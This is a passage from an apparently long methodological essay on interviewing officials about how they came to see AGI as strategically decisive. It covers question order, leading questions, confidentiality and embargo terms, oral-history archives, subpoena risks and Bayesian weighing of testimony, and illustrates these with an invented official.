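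In *Working with interviews in Process Tracing evaluation methods*, Camacho Garland, Beach and Schmitt (2025) report conflicting accounts of a programme they evaluated. It sent staff from public job agencies to work for a few months in an advice centre, where they were meant to learn how to counsel returning migrants. The centre's manager described a structured programme with a work plan, but two people who had been through it said it had little structure. Months later the evaluators interviewed a new manager, who hadn't set up the programme and so had less reason to defend it. The new manager admitted that the curriculum was still in progress, and a copy of the work plan from the donor helped to settle the matter.

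The evaluators asked each side different questions. They asked people what they did, what they intended and how they understood the other side's actions, and avoided asking for theories about what had caused what. This was sensible, because people are often poor judges of what influenced them. The executive should therefore describe what he told Reyes, what he wanted from her and what he wrote to colleagues the next day. He should also say which officials he failed to persuade, because admitting failures makes his claimed successes more believable. The interviewer shouldn't tell him or Reyes what the other has said.

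Interviewing both experts and the decision-makers they may have influenced can also reveal meetings that nobody recorded. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo describe a study by Olga Löblová of how communities of experts influence policy. Löblová interviewed both groups and learned of dinner parties and informal meetings that didn't appear in the experts' CVs.

Aides are often better witnesses than either side. An aide who drafted Reyes's memos may remember where a paragraph came from, while Reyes remembers only that she agreed with it. Aides have also had less practice at telling the story in public. One researcher whom Solarino and Aguinis consulted found it easier to get honest answers from managers just below the top and from former executives than from serving executives.

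Colleagues who heard the same pitch and rejected it are useful for comparison. Suppose eight officials attended a dinner and only one, Reyes, left persuaded. If the other seven remember the same argument, something about her must explain the difference, such as an earlier briefing or a worry about a particular rival. If they remember only small talk, the dinner probably mattered less than she thinks.

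### In what order

Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo recommend interviewing people in the order of the causal chain. Oliver Kaplan did this when he studied how Colombian villages protected themselves in the civil war. He asked villagers what they had done, then asked former fighters how they had reacted. He learned from the villagers' answers which protective campaigns to ask the fighters about, and the answers helped him notice what the fighters left out. For Reyes, the order would be the executive, then the aide, then Reyes herself.

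But an interviewer who begins with the executive may spend the remaining interviews looking for his influence, a risk Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo acknowledge. Solarino and Aguinis would start with the people most likely to challenge the researcher's assumptions and leave the most senior until late, when the researcher knows the subject well. The interviewer could take account of both concerns by starting with one official who rejected the strategic view and then following the chain.

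However, interviewees forget details while the researcher waits. Widner cites survey research suggesting that people can't recall about 20 percent of the critical details of events after a year, and 60 percent after five. Reyes may remember an important dinner better than that, but her memory of it won't improve between 2026 and 2028. The best solution would be a short early interview to record her own account and a longer one after the researcher has seen the documents. But few of the researchers in Solarino and Aguinis's survey got a second interview, so a researcher offered only one should take it whenever it comes.

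Questions within an interview can also follow the order of events. The closest model for interviews about AGI is Ezequiel González-Ocantos's research on Latin American judges. He thought campaigners had changed how judges saw human rights cases by teaching them international law. The judges had reason to hide this, because some of the campaigners were also parties to the cases.

He began by asking one judge what the main obstacles to these cases had been in the 1990s. An answer that mentioned only politics would have counted against the interviewer's theory. He then asked about legal training, followed by "How did you become persuaded of the validity and viability of these arguments?", and named the campaigners' seminars only in the last question. The judge had already mentioned both the lack of legal arguments and the campaigners' help when answering the first question.

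That answer is much stronger evidence than a yes to the last question would have been. The second question was weaker than the others because it told the judge what colleagues in other countries had said and asked whether he or she agreed. If the interview had depended on the answer to the second question, the judge might have just gone along with those colleagues.

The advice to follow the chain comes from experience rather than from a test of whether it makes answers more accurate. Still, there is good reason not to work backwards, because someone who has just explained why AGI justified an export order in 2025 will be tempted to describe her 2022 views as leading neatly up to it.

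### Asking about rival explanations

A theory can look well supported because nobody asked about the alternatives. Juan Masullo studied why some Colombian villages refused to cooperate with armed groups. Other researchers thought a single shocking act of violence had prompted the refusals. Few villagers mentioned one in his first interviews, but this was weak evidence because he hadn't asked. He went back with questions about possible triggers, and people who had been present for the decision said no such event had played a part in it.

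If Reyes never mentions a campaigner, the interviewer should ask about campaigners before concluding that they didn't matter. The interviewer should also ask about explanations that involve no persuader, such as a rival's new data centre or a belief she has held since university. A researcher may also need to interview different people for each explanation, since a sample chosen to study the dinner wouldn't include the intelligence analyst who assessed the data centre.

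### Interviews that hide the topic

Anyone who agrees to an interview about AGI will talk about AGI, so the interviewer can't tell whether they were already thinking about it. Evaluators of advocacy campaigns address this problem with the bellwether method. Harvard Family Research Project's *Evaluating an Issue's Position on the Policy Agenda* describes the method as a way to find out whether an issue is gaining the visibility and momentum needed for political action.

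*Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation*, by Julia Coffman and Ehren Reed, describes structured interviews with "bellwethers", influential people who follow many areas of policy. The interviews help evaluators learn where an issue stands on the agenda, how decision-makers talk about it and how likely they are to act. Evaluators include some bellwethers with no special connection to the issue, and tell interviewees only that the conversation will cover a range of policies. AEA365, a blog for evaluators, explains that this lets them judge more objectively where the issue stands relative to other issues.

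An interviewer might ask a senior defence official which three developments will most affect the country's security over the next ten years. An official who brings up AGI unprompted has shown more interest in it than one who agrees, when asked, that it matters. By late 2026 most officials would probably mention some kind of AI, so the interviewer should listen for the claim that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage. If the official hasn't mentioned AI by near the end, the interviewer can raise it.

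The method shows what is on officials' minds, but not how it got there. Repeating it every year with people in similar posts could show when AGI became a common concern. It works poorly if an official's staff look up the interviewer and find ten papers about AI. It also conflicts with Widner's advice to explain what a study is for, which helps people understand what details to provide. A researcher should therefore use it with different people from those who give a full account of their views. (Concealing the topic also affects what they can consent to.)

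### Ten questions for a former national-security official

Suppose Reyes has left office and agrees to talk for ninety minutes. The interviewer knows about the dinner, the intelligence assessment and a campaigner's chart that an aide passed to Reyes, but doesn't mention them until the last question.

1. **"Let's go back to October 2022, your first month in the job. What took up most of your time?"** This guards against hindsight. If Reyes now thinks that AI was always central to her work, she has to start with a month in which it may not have come up, and her diary can confirm her answer.

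2. **"At the end of that year, what did you expect AI to mean for the country's security over the next ten years, if anything?"** The interviewer repeats the question for the week of the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and for the day in 2025 when she signed the chip order. This makes it harder for her present view to replace her old ones. It also shows roughly when she changed her mind without asking her for a turning point.

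3. **"When people in your office talked about AGI at the time of the summit, what did they mean?"** She and the interviewer may otherwise use the word for different things.

4. **"How much did you think then that it mattered which country built it first?"** This separates the strategic view from a forecast. She may have expected AGI by 2030 and thought that coming second would be fine.

5. **"What happened between the summit and the chip order that affected how you saw AI?"** The question doesn't suggest a source, so any source she names is her own choice. The interviewer keeps asking "What else?" until she runs out, since the first answer may be the one she always gives.

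6. **"Which arguments about AI did you hear in those years and not believe?"** This guards against confusing exposure with adoption. She has probably told this story less often, so she is less likely to have a polished answer.

7. **"Who in the office saw it differently?"** Former officials tend to recommend their friends. This question produces names of people who might contradict her.

8. **"What did you change in the draft chip order before you signed it?"** Asking whether AGI influenced the order would invite her to say yes. A change to the text is something she did, and the drafts may still exist. If she changed nothing, her new belief may have had little effect.

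9. **"Is there anything from the time that we could look at together, such as a diary or a memo?"** Documents can correct dates and bring back forgotten meetings. They come late because people sometimes defer to a document instead of remembering, as Joseph Presel did when he saw the Finnish record of his remarks.

10. **"I'm going to read out some people, papers and meetings. Did you come across each of them at the time?"** The list includes the executive, the assessment and the campaigner's chart, and the interviewer asks what she made of each one she recognises. This gives her a chance to mention an advocate she had forgotten or preferred to leave out. The list also includes a report published after she left office. If she remembers reading that in 2024 too, her other answers to this question are worth less.

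If Reyes has only twenty minutes, the interviewer should keep the second, fifth and tenth questions. Most interviews with powerful people need this flexibility. Solarino and Aguinis found that 83 percent of the researchers they surveyed used a semi-structured format, and that some let people talk freely while checking their notes for anything not yet covered.

### A leading question and its repair

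A journalist might ask Reyes, "How did that dinner convince you that AGI would decide the balance of power?" The question assumes that the executive made the argument, that she came to believe it and that he was the reason. She could correct these assumptions, but telling a story about the dinner is easier.

A better version starts with the date: "In the spring of 2023, what did you think AI would mean for the balance of power?" The interviewer then asks what, if anything, had changed by the end of the following year. If she still hasn't mentioned the dinner by the last question, the interviewer can say, "You had dinner with him that March. What do you remember of the conversation?" This reveals that the interviewer knows about the dinner, but not what effect it is supposed to have had.

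Asking people to recall a particular time before they answer can change their answers considerably. Widner compares two interviews from 2015 about the American military's response to Ebola in West Africa. One person, asked only how useful the response had been, called it irrelevant because the treatment centres opened after the epidemic had ended. The other interviewer first asked the person to think back to August and September 2014, when the outbreak was getting much worse in Liberia. This person explained that models at the time predicted over a million infections, and the military had prepared for that. The second answer shows why the decision made sense at the time. These were two different people, though, so the question may not explain all of the difference.

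Interviewers can also lead people by how they react. Widner recommends neutral encouragement, such as "Thanks, we are interested in details like these", to draw out more without favouring an answer. An interviewer who says "So that was the turning point!" shows Reyes which story they want.

A leading question can occasionally be useful. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo note that if a question strongly pushes someone to endorse a rival explanation and they still say no, the researcher has better grounds for rejecting that explanation. An interviewer who suspects that the executive persuaded Reyes could say, "It must have been the intelligence assessment that convinced you." If she disagreed, the interviewer would have more reason to doubt that the assessment convinced her. Her agreement would be weak evidence because the question invited it.

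### Access, status and rehearsed answers

Getting the interview is often the hardest part. In Solarino and Aguinis's survey, 78 percent of researchers named access as one of their main problems. Robert Thomas, who studied executives, needed almost two years of calls and meetings with assistants to see two people at one manufacturer. Assistants can also help researchers get interviews, and one contacted about 60 people for another researcher. Everyone surveyed had published their interviews in leading journals, so their advice may leave out approaches that usually fail.

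The first people to agree to an interview may not be typical. Widner warns that some have political ambitions and hope the interview will help them. In AI policy, they may also be looking for a job at a laboratory or defending a decision that has become unpopular. Reporting only the completed interviews hides this problem, so researchers should report the refusals too.

Powerful people often test the interviewer. Steven Vaughan, who was studying a British law, wrote "Part IIA" where a lawyer expected "Part 2A". The lawyer pointed out the mistake, and Vaughan became more deferential. An interviewer who confuses GPT-3 with GPT-4 could lose a former AI adviser's respect just as easily. Preparation helps, but an interviewer who knows a great deal may be too ready to fill in the adviser's answers. Asking the adviser what she understood by a scaling law would show what she knew at the time, even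 if the interviewer could explain it better.

Interviewing someone famous can also make a researcher too impressed to doubt them. Solarino and Aguinis suggest challenging people by citing a third party's account. An interviewer might tell Sunak that TIME's sources remember him raising the risks, and ask why they would remember it that way. He can then explain the disagreement without feeling that the interviewer is calling him a liar.

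Sunak has already told his version on a podcast, so asking him to repeat it would waste the interview. The interviewer should ask about what he left out, such as who briefed him the day before and which officials were nervous about a summit. Some researchers repeat an important question later in different words to see whether the answer changes. Others avoid this because a busy executive may think they didn't understand the first answer.

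Interviewers can have a stake in the answers too. If a foundation that funds AI campaigners sends someone to ask Reyes whether campaigners influenced her, she can guess which answer would please them. If a company sends a researcher, she could guess that they want the opposite answer. The foundation could pay for the study but leave the interviews to people who gain nothing from the result. Before they begin, these interviewers should write down whom they expect Reyes to name and what answer would change their minds. Someone who hasn't seen these predictions should then read the transcripts.

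### Asking at the time instead

Repeated surveys avoid many of these difficulties because they record opinions when people hold them, before they can forget them or adjust them to fit later events. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* put the same questions to 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, about half a year on either side of ChatGPT's release. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans.

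The survey also found less change than people's stories about ChatGPT would suggest. The share of officials expecting AI's overall effects up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent. But their expectations for particular things between 2025 and 2050, such as jobs, democracy or the chance of a great-power war, did not change by a statistically significant amount. A survey of this size could have missed small changes, especially since each official saw only some of the questions. Even so, an official who now says that ChatGPT made local politicians fear for jobs may remember a bigger change than there was.

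The two waves used separate samples, so they can't show how many individuals changed their minds. Support for regulation would rise by 18 points if 18 percent of officials started supporting it and none stopped, or if all 44 percent who hadn't supported it started and 26 percent stopped. Part of the rise could also come from differences between the two samples.

A panel, which questions the same people each time, would show who changed their minds. Interviewers could also ask people to recall their previous answers, and measure how far each person's memory differed from what they had said, as Gregory Markus did with American voters. But if Reyes changed her mind between two yearly surveys, the panel wouldn't show whether the cause was the March dinner or something else, such as OpenAI's release of GPT-4 that same month. Asking every three months what she had recently read, seen and heard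 about AI would narrow the possibilities, though the repeated questions might make her think about AI more than she otherwise would.

Surveys also miss beliefs that nobody thought to ask about. The main questions for local officials covered AI's effects and possible policies, not AGI or whether the first country to build it would dominate the others. Most of these officials didn't expect to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so their answers are weak evidence about what people in Reyes's position believe. Senior national-security officials would be harder to recruit and more worried about leaks.

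Researchers can no longer run a panel study that starts in 2022, so they need interviews and documents to study Reyes's generation. They could still start one with the members of Congress who take office in January 2027, asking the new members what they think about AGI before companies and campaigners have had much time to brief them.

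## What can be recorded and published, and when?

Suppose Anna Reyes agrees to the ninety-minute interview on the condition that nobody learns what she says about the executive until he no longer runs his company. The interviewer could publish her words without her name, or keep the whole recording closed until he retires. She would probably speak more freely under either arrangement than if her words were published under her name next month, but readers would find it harder to check what she said.

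### On the record, on background, under embargo

Someone who speaks on the record lets the researcher publish her words and her name. Readers can then compare her account with her earlier statements, find out who employs her now and ask other people who were there.

When an interviewee speaks on background, the researcher may publish what she says but may describe her only in words they have agreed on, such as "a former senior official". Readers can check the events she describes, but not her interests or whether she was present. For example, they can't tell whether TIME's two unnamed sources on Rishi Sunak's meeting worked for him or for the companies. People define "background" slightly differently, so the researcher and interviewee should write down what they mean by it before the recording starts.

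Under an embargo, a complete interview stays closed until a set date or event, and readers can verify nothing before then. Once it opens, they can usually verify more than they could from a published quotation, because they see the questions as well as the answers. By then, though, some of the people who could contradict the interviewee may be dead.

Promising confidentiality may produce less candour than researchers hope. In a 2000 study, Anthony Ong and David Weiss gave students a chance to cheat and later asked whether they had. Of those who had cheated, 74 percent admitted it anonymously, but only 25 percent did when the researchers knew who they were and promised not to tell. An interviewer always knows who Reyes is, so she is closer to the second group.

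### When a description fits one person

Dean Ball told Statecraft that the White House science office probably had 25 or 30 staff when he left in 2025. After a reorganisation of the National Security Council that May, he said, "anything vaguely AI-related" came to him by default. The description "a former Trump White House AI adviser" would have fitted very few people that autumn. If a writer quoting this adviser had added that he or she helped draft the AI Action Plan, most readers in Washington would have guessed Ball.

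People can also accidentally give clues about someone they decline to name. Ball wouldn't name the person who had advised him to visit agencies, because it was a private conversation. But Ball had already called him "an effective former guest of yours", and the podcast's guests are public.

The executive would recognise Reyes from any mention of a dinner in March 2023, even if no other reader did. The researcher could leave out the month and call her "a senior official in an allied country", but then nobody could compare her story with visitor logs. Reyes should see the exact passage and description before publication, since she knows who might recognise her. The researcher could also give a list of names to an archive, which could confirm that the interviewees exist and held the posts the researcher describes.

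### Who controls a presidential oral history

People interviewed by the Miller Center own their words until they sign them over in a deed of gift, and they decide when the interview opens to the public, according to the center's *About the William J. Clinton Presidential History Project*. They can also edit their transcripts. In its *From the director*, Russell Riley, who co-chairs the programme, argues that without these rights people "will edit what they speak into the recorder". Riley is defending his own programme's rules, but he has watched many officials decide what to say.

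Oral history interviews can take many years to be released. The Miller Center recorded 134 interviews about the Clinton presidency over ten years. Roughly half came out in November 2014, almost 14 years after Clinton left office, and the rest had to wait until each speaker was comfortable with their release (Government Executive, *Interviews Show the Secret History of the Clinton White House*, 2014). The Obama collection, which the Center opened in March 2026, includes interviews with 37 officials, out of the nearly 80 people who took part (Miller Center, *Presidential Oral Histories*). The most sensitive interviews probably stay closed the longest, so the open ones may give a tamer picture of the administration.

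Columbia University opened its own Obama archive much faster. It recorded the interviews between 2019 and 2023 and released them on 17 February 2026, according to its *Complete Obama Presidency Oral History Archive Is Now Available* (2026). All but three are fully available online, according to Columbia University Libraries' catalogue, *Barack Obama Presidency oral history collection*. Two are closed until 2030, and people can watch Oprah Winfrey's only on a locked-down laptop in the reading room.

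Columbia's interviewees could change their transcripts too, but Mary Marshall Clark, who directed its oral history centre, said that people rarely do (quoted in Library Journal's *Columbia to Produce Obama Presidential Oral History*). The university planned to own the material jointly with the Obama Foundation while keeping full editorial control. About 100 of its interviewees were ordinary people, who had fewer secrets to protect. The officials may have been more guarded because they expected publication by 2026. If any of the officials also spoke to the Miller Center, a researcher could compare their accounts of the same decision under the two sets of terms.

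Readers also need to know whether a speaker cut anything. The historians of the US House of Representatives let interviewees review transcripts but discourage large changes and note any substantial ones, according to their *Project Description*. That would be a good rule for interviews about AGI, since Reyes could remove the evidence of the executive's influence by deleting one sentence.

### What the speaker signs

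Columbia's archive stopped requiring people to transfer copyright in 2019 and now asks for a non-exclusive licence, which leaves them free to use their words elsewhere (Columbia University Libraries' *An A-to-Z of Oral History at Columbia* (2024)). But a licence can still grant broad rights. The sample contract in Columbia University Libraries' *Oral History Agreement* (2018) lets the interviewer use the interview in any medium for as long as copyright lasts. It also replaces all earlier agreements between the two sides, so if Reyes signed it after the interviewer had promised by email to wait until 2035, the promise might no longer count.

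A form from the Southern Oral History Program has a space for an opening date and boxes to require the speaker's permission before anyone reads or quotes the interview. Reyes could use the form to close only the part about the executive, if the archive agreed to split the recording.

Consent is harder when the interviewer hides the topic, as in the bellwether method. The interviewer should reveal the topic before the conversation ends and let the person withdraw their answers. An ethics committee may want to approve the plan first.

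### A Biden project

The Miller Center is recording an oral history of the Biden presidency, under Barbara Perry, alongside one of Donald Trump's first term. Some officials who worked for both Barack Obama and Joe Biden couldn't be interviewed until 2025, so the Center asked them about both administrations, according to its *Diving into the Trump 45 and Biden years*.

The Center's description of the project doesn't mention AI. Interviewers who speak to national-security staff will probably ask about the chip controls, but they could cover those thoroughly without asking how anyone came to believe in AGI. Researchers who care about the question could offer the Center a page of questions now. The Center spends about a hundred hours preparing a typical briefing book for its interviewers, which could easily include a timeline of what each official read and said about AI.

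If the Biden interviews take as long to appear as the Center's Obama and Clinton collections did, the first large release will come between about 2034 and 2038.

### State secrets and company contracts

American officials with access to the most sensitive intelligence promise to submit anything they write about it for government review before publication, and the promise lasts for life. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take Frank Snepp's earnings from a book about his CIA work in Vietnam because he had not submitted it for review, though the government did not claim in court that the book revealed any secrets. Former officials can send an interview transcript for review before they release it, which adds months and may lead to cuts.

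These rules also skew the evidence. If a secret assessment of a rival's data centres convinced Reyes, she can't describe it, but she can talk about a dinner, an essay or a public model. Interviews like this would make secret intelligence look less influential than it was. The interviewer could ask whether something she can't discuss mattered more than what she has mentioned. She may be able to answer yes or no without giving details.

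Recordings can expose a careless speaker. Biden recorded conversations with his ghostwriter, Mark Zwonitzer, for a 2017 memoir, and a special counsel later obtained them while investigating how Biden had handled classified papers. In July 2026 an appeals court blocked their release by the Justice Department for ten days, according to CBS News' *Appeals court temporarily blocks Justice Department's release of Biden conversations with biographer*. *Biden audio tapes released with references to classified notes* (Deese, 2026) reports that the tapes came out after Biden gave up his legal fight. In them, he appears to share classified information, according to ABC News' *Joe Biden interviews with memoir ghostwriter reveal him discussing sensitive information* (2026).

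Contracts can limit what executives, former employees and investors say. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released most of them from the promise. Other agreements still protect trade secrets, and an investor may have signed one with every company in their portfolio. A promise not to criticise a company might also affect what a former employee says about its chief executive's foresight, so the interviewer should ask each person what they have signed.

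### The Belfast Project

Between 2001 and 2006, Boston College recorded former members of armed groups from the conflict in Northern Ireland. The journalist Ed Moloney directed the project, and Anthony McIntyre, who had been imprisoned as a member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), interviewed other former members. Each speaker's contract kept the tapes closed until the speaker's death and gave the speaker "the ultimate power of release". Moloney's agreement with the college had required a guarantee only "to the extent American law allows". Letters Blogatory's *The First Circuit’s Belfast Project Decision* (2012) points out that the speakers' contracts left out this limit.

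In 2010 Moloney published a book based partly on interviews with the late IRA commander Brendan Hughes, which revealed that the archive existed. The following year the US Justice Department, acting for the British authorities, demanded tapes that might help solve the murder of Jean McConville, a Belfast mother of ten whom the IRA killed in 1972. The college handed over Hughes's interviews because he was dead, but resisted giving up those of Dolours Price, another former IRA member. A judge ordered it to surrender them in January 2012, according to Courthouse News.

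Moloney and McIntyre brought their own case and lost. The appeals court relied on a 1972 Supreme Court decision that reporters must answer a grand jury's questions about their sources, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported. In May 2013 the same court narrowed an order against the college (Torruella, 2013). The college had to give up 11 more interviews but could keep 74 that had no bearing on the murder, according to the Reporters Committee.

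In 2019 a Belfast judge refused to let a jury hear the tapes that prosecutors attributed to Ivor Bell, a former IRA leader, and the jury cleared him. The judge thought the tapes were unreliable because the promise of secrecy had left the speaker free to lie and exaggerate as well as to tell the truth. An embargo could have the same effect on an official who wants to settle a score with a colleague and expects nobody to read the interview for twenty years.

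### What a lawsuit could reach

If a researcher had interviewed OpenAI's founders in 2022, both sides in Elon Musk's lawsuit would have wanted the interviews as evidence, much like the emails and journal that became trial exhibits. A court could still have ordered the researcher to hand them over, even if they had been sealed until 2040.

A company would probably have more trouble getting interview recordings than a murder investigator would, though. In 1998, while fighting the government's antitrust case, Microsoft demanded tapes and notes from interviews that two business professors, Michael Cusumano and David Yoffie, had done with staff at its rival Netscape. The appeals court that later ruled on the Belfast tapes refused to enforce the demand. It thought that scholars' confidential interviews deserved protection similar to journalists', and that Microsoft could question Netscape's staff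 itself.

Resisting a demand takes time and money, even if the demand fails. During Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it. Tyler Johnston, who runs one of them, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. A small research team might struggle to pay lawyers to resist such a demand.

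Researchers should therefore tell Reyes that they will keep her interview closed as far as the law allows, and name the organisation that would fight a subpoena. Boston College, which held the tapes, chose not to appeal against the order to hand over Price's interviews. The team should also avoid recording secrets it doesn't need and store names separately from transcripts. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case, so a confidential transcript pasted into a chatbot could be kept even after the team deletes it.

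It is too late to destroy recordings once someone is likely to demand them. Zwonitzer deleted some of his tapes of Biden after learning of the special counsel's investigation. Investigators recovered most of them, and the special counsel considered charging him with obstruction but decided not to.

### When government papers open

Under the Presidential Records Act, anyone can request a president's papers five years after he leaves office, though he may keep some kinds closed for twelve years, including confidential advice from his staff. Biden left office on 20 January 2025, so people can request his papers from 20 January 2030. They include the papers of the National Security Council, where Jake Sullivan and Ben Buchanan worked.

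British government departments must transfer the files they select for preservation to the National Archives within 20 years of the latest paper in each file. A file on Sunak's meeting that officials closed in 2023 is due in 2043, but one they kept adding papers to until he left office in July 2024 is due in 2044.

| Papers | When people can first request them | When the main limits on internal advice end |
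|---|---|---|
| Biden White House, including the 2023 order on AI | January 2030 | January 2037 |
| White House science office and US departments, 2023 | Now | 2048 |
| Downing Street and British departments, 2023 | Now | 2043 or soon after |
| Trump White House, second term | January 2034 | January 2041 |

These are the earliest realistic dates, and they assume the laws don't change. Archivists have to review the papers, and people who request them from presidential libraries often wait years. Classified US records from 2023 aren't due for automatic declassification until the end of 2048, with exceptions. No law sets a date for opening the files of OpenAI or Anthropic.

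The briefing that Sunak received before 24 May 2023 is still worth requesting now, because a request would take little effort even though it might fail. Under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, officials can withhold policy advice only if they judge that the public interest favours secrecy, and requesters can appeal. In March 2025 *New Scientist* used the Act to obtain conversations that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had held with ChatGPT, including one about which podcasts he should appear on. By convention, former ministers can also consult papers they handled in office, so Sunak could probably check his own account if an interviewer persuaded him to.

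### Interview now or wait?

The first requests for Biden's papers can't go in until January 2030, nearly seven years after the spring of 2023. An interviewer who waits for Sunak's files will be asking about events twenty years old. Potential interviewees may also die during the wait. Henry Kissinger, whose 2018 essay impressed Jim Mattis, died in November 2023, and Riley says nothing discourages his team more than reading the obituary of an official they had meant to interview.

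Riley reports that former Trump officials are agreeing to interviews at the normal pace even though Trump is president again. We don't know how candid they are, and the usual argument for waiting is that people speak more freely once they and their colleagues have left power.

Early interviews can also help the people who gave them. Stuart Eizenstat, Jimmy Carter's domestic policy adviser, relied partly on his own Miller Center interview when he wrote a book about Carter's presidency decades later. Recording Reyes's account in 2027 would also let researchers compare it with whatever she says after seeing the documents. If they wait until 2043, they may not be able to tell her memories from what she has just read.

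The best plan is probably still to interview each person twice, once now, with the interview sealed where necessary, and again when the papers open. The first interview should cover what the files are unlikely to contain, such as whom the person trusted and which arguments they dismissed. The second can cover dates and wording. Researchers who can fund only one round should do it now, because many of the memories will be gone by 2043, while the documents will probably survive.

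### What political scientists leave out

In *Elite Interviewing in Political Science*, Tuncel examined how researchers report elite interviews. Of 14,750 articles published in 13 leading journals between 2000 and 2023, 145 used elite interviews as a primary form of interviewing.

About 26 percent of the 145 articles didn't disclose how many people the researchers had interviewed. About 71 percent didn't explain how the researchers recruited interviewees, and 82 percent didn't list them, even by job. Only 10 percent published the interview questions. Researchers anonymised everyone in 70 percent of the articles, but about 88 percent of all 145 gave no reason for naming people or withholding their names. Only 17 percent mentioned informed consent, and two articles offered transcripts or recordings on request.

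These figures reflect what authors reported, and some authors may have done careful work without describing it. Articles with an online appendix about the interviews disclosed more, although this may be because authors who care about openness are more likely to write one. Özlem Tuncel recommends that researchers justify their sample in every study and report how they recruited people, conducted the interviews, obtained consent and protected confidentiality.

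A study of AGI views needs to disclose some further things, because interests, dates and definitions matter so much to the answers:

- who paid for the study, and what the funder hoped to learn
- how many people the researchers approached, how many refused, and what kinds of posts the refusers held
- the date of each interview, and the terms on which each person spoke
- each person's current ties to AI companies, advocates and their funders, unless these would identify them
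- the exact questions, including where in the interview "AGI" first came up and who used the term first
- what each speaker meant by AGI
- which documents the speaker saw, and whether this was before or after giving an account
- whether the speaker edited the transcript, and roughly what kind of material came out
- which claims the researchers checked against documents, and which ones failed
- where the recordings are, and when they will open

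When interviewees speak on background, researchers can report some details only for the whole group. For instance, they could say that nine of twenty interviewees now have ties to AI companies without saying which nine.

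## How much should one person's account change our minds?

Suppose Anna Reyes, the invented official, tells an interviewer that watching AI improve convinced her it would decide the balance of power. Her remark supports that explanation only if she would be more likely to say this when it was true than when something else had convinced her. If she would be just as likely to say it either way, we learn nothing about where her view came from, even if she is sincere.

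### Likelihood ratios

Fairfield and Charman (2017) show how to apply this to interviews in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*. In one of their examples, a president's close adviser says that Congress agreed to negotiate a pension reform after the president warned the public that the money was running out. The public appeal may have worked, or the president's chief of staff may have bribed members of Congress, in which case the adviser might well tell the same story to hide the bribery.

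The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under another. Say the adviser would tell this story with probability 0.9 if the appeal worked and 0.6 if the bribes did. The ratio is then 1.5. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds we started with by the ratio, so even odds become three to two in favour of the appeal. (These figures are invented, as are all those about Reyes below.)

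Fairfield and Charman insist that the evidence here is that the adviser made the statement. Other researchers have tried to judge a statement's accuracy separately before using it, but its accuracy depends on which explanation is true. The same adviser is honest if nobody paid bribes and mistaken or lying if somebody did.

The ratio also depends on the rival explanation. A suspect's glove found at a murder scene is strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is the glove owner's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it. "Did an advocate persuade Reyes or not?" is therefore a poor question, because "not" covers too many possibilities, which the researcher has to name.

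### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Many political scientists sort evidence using tests that Stephen Van Evera described in 1997. An explanation has to pass a hoop test to remain credible, but passing adds little support. Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports an explanation, but its absence barely weakens it. The table compares the explanation that Reyes's view came from an advocate's paper with the explanation that it came from the progress she saw in AI.

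| Evidence | Probability if the paper persuaded her | Probability if progress did | If we find it | If we don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test: the paper reached her office before her view changed | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 to 1 for the paper | 10 to 1 against the paper |
| Smoking gun: a note from that week in which she says the paper changed her mind | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 to 1 for the paper | 1.2 to 1 against the paper |

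The ten-to-one figure assumes that her office kept nearly complete records. If it didn't, failing to find the paper would mean much less.

Fairfield and Charman would drop labels such as "smoking gun" because evidence varies by degree. They note that the political scientist Andrew Bennett once illustrated a smoking gun with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, a ratio of only four, whereas they would reserve "decisive" for ratios of around a thousand. The labels are still useful for deciding what to look for.

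Fairfield and Charman reanalysed Fairfield's study of a 2005 Chilean reform that ended a tax subsidy for the rich. Fairfield had argued that the right-wing opposition gave way because the president publicly challenged it to act on its own campaign talk about inequality. Government informants said that the right had blocked the same change every time it came up before. Fairfield and Charman judged this testimony a thousand times likelier under Fairfield's explanation than if Chile's consensual institutions had produced the reform, since those institutions had been the same when the earlier attempts failed. But they judged it only twice as likely as if the right's wealthy supporters simply had less at stake by 2005, so it did little to rule out that explanation.

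### A worked example

Reyes's view may have come from advocates' writings, company briefings or the progress she observed in AI. We have no reason to favour any of these three explanations, so we give each a probability of one third.

Reyes tells the interviewer that progress convinced her. If that is true, she would say so with probability 0.8. If advocates or companies convinced her, she might still credit progress, with probability 0.5, because it is a respectable reason to give and she may not know what convinced her. We multiply each explanation's prior probability by the probability that she would give this account if that explanation were true, then divide each result by the sum of the three so that they add up to one.

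The researcher then finds an email that Reyes sent shortly before she first spoke about AGI. In it, Reyes forwards an advocate's paper to colleagues and says she agrees with it. We repeat the calculation.

| | Advocates' writings | Company briefings | Observed progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Probability of her account | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| After her account | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
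| Probability of the email | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| After the email | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The email changes the result more than her account does because it is six times more likely if advocates persuaded her than if progress did. Her account was only 1.6 times more likely if progress persuaded her than if either rival explanation was true. The email would have been weak evidence, despite being a document, if she had forwarded the paper with only "FYI", because she might have done that almost as often under any of the explanations.

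Readers who disagree with the result can identify which probabilities they would change. Someone who thinks officials often praise papers out of politeness might raise both of the email's lower probabilities to 0.3, which would cut the figure for advocates to 0.43. Someone who doubts that advocates matter might start with 0.1 for advocates, 0.3 for companies and 0.6 for progress. With the original likelihoods, that reader would end up with 0.30 for advocates and 0.48 for progress.

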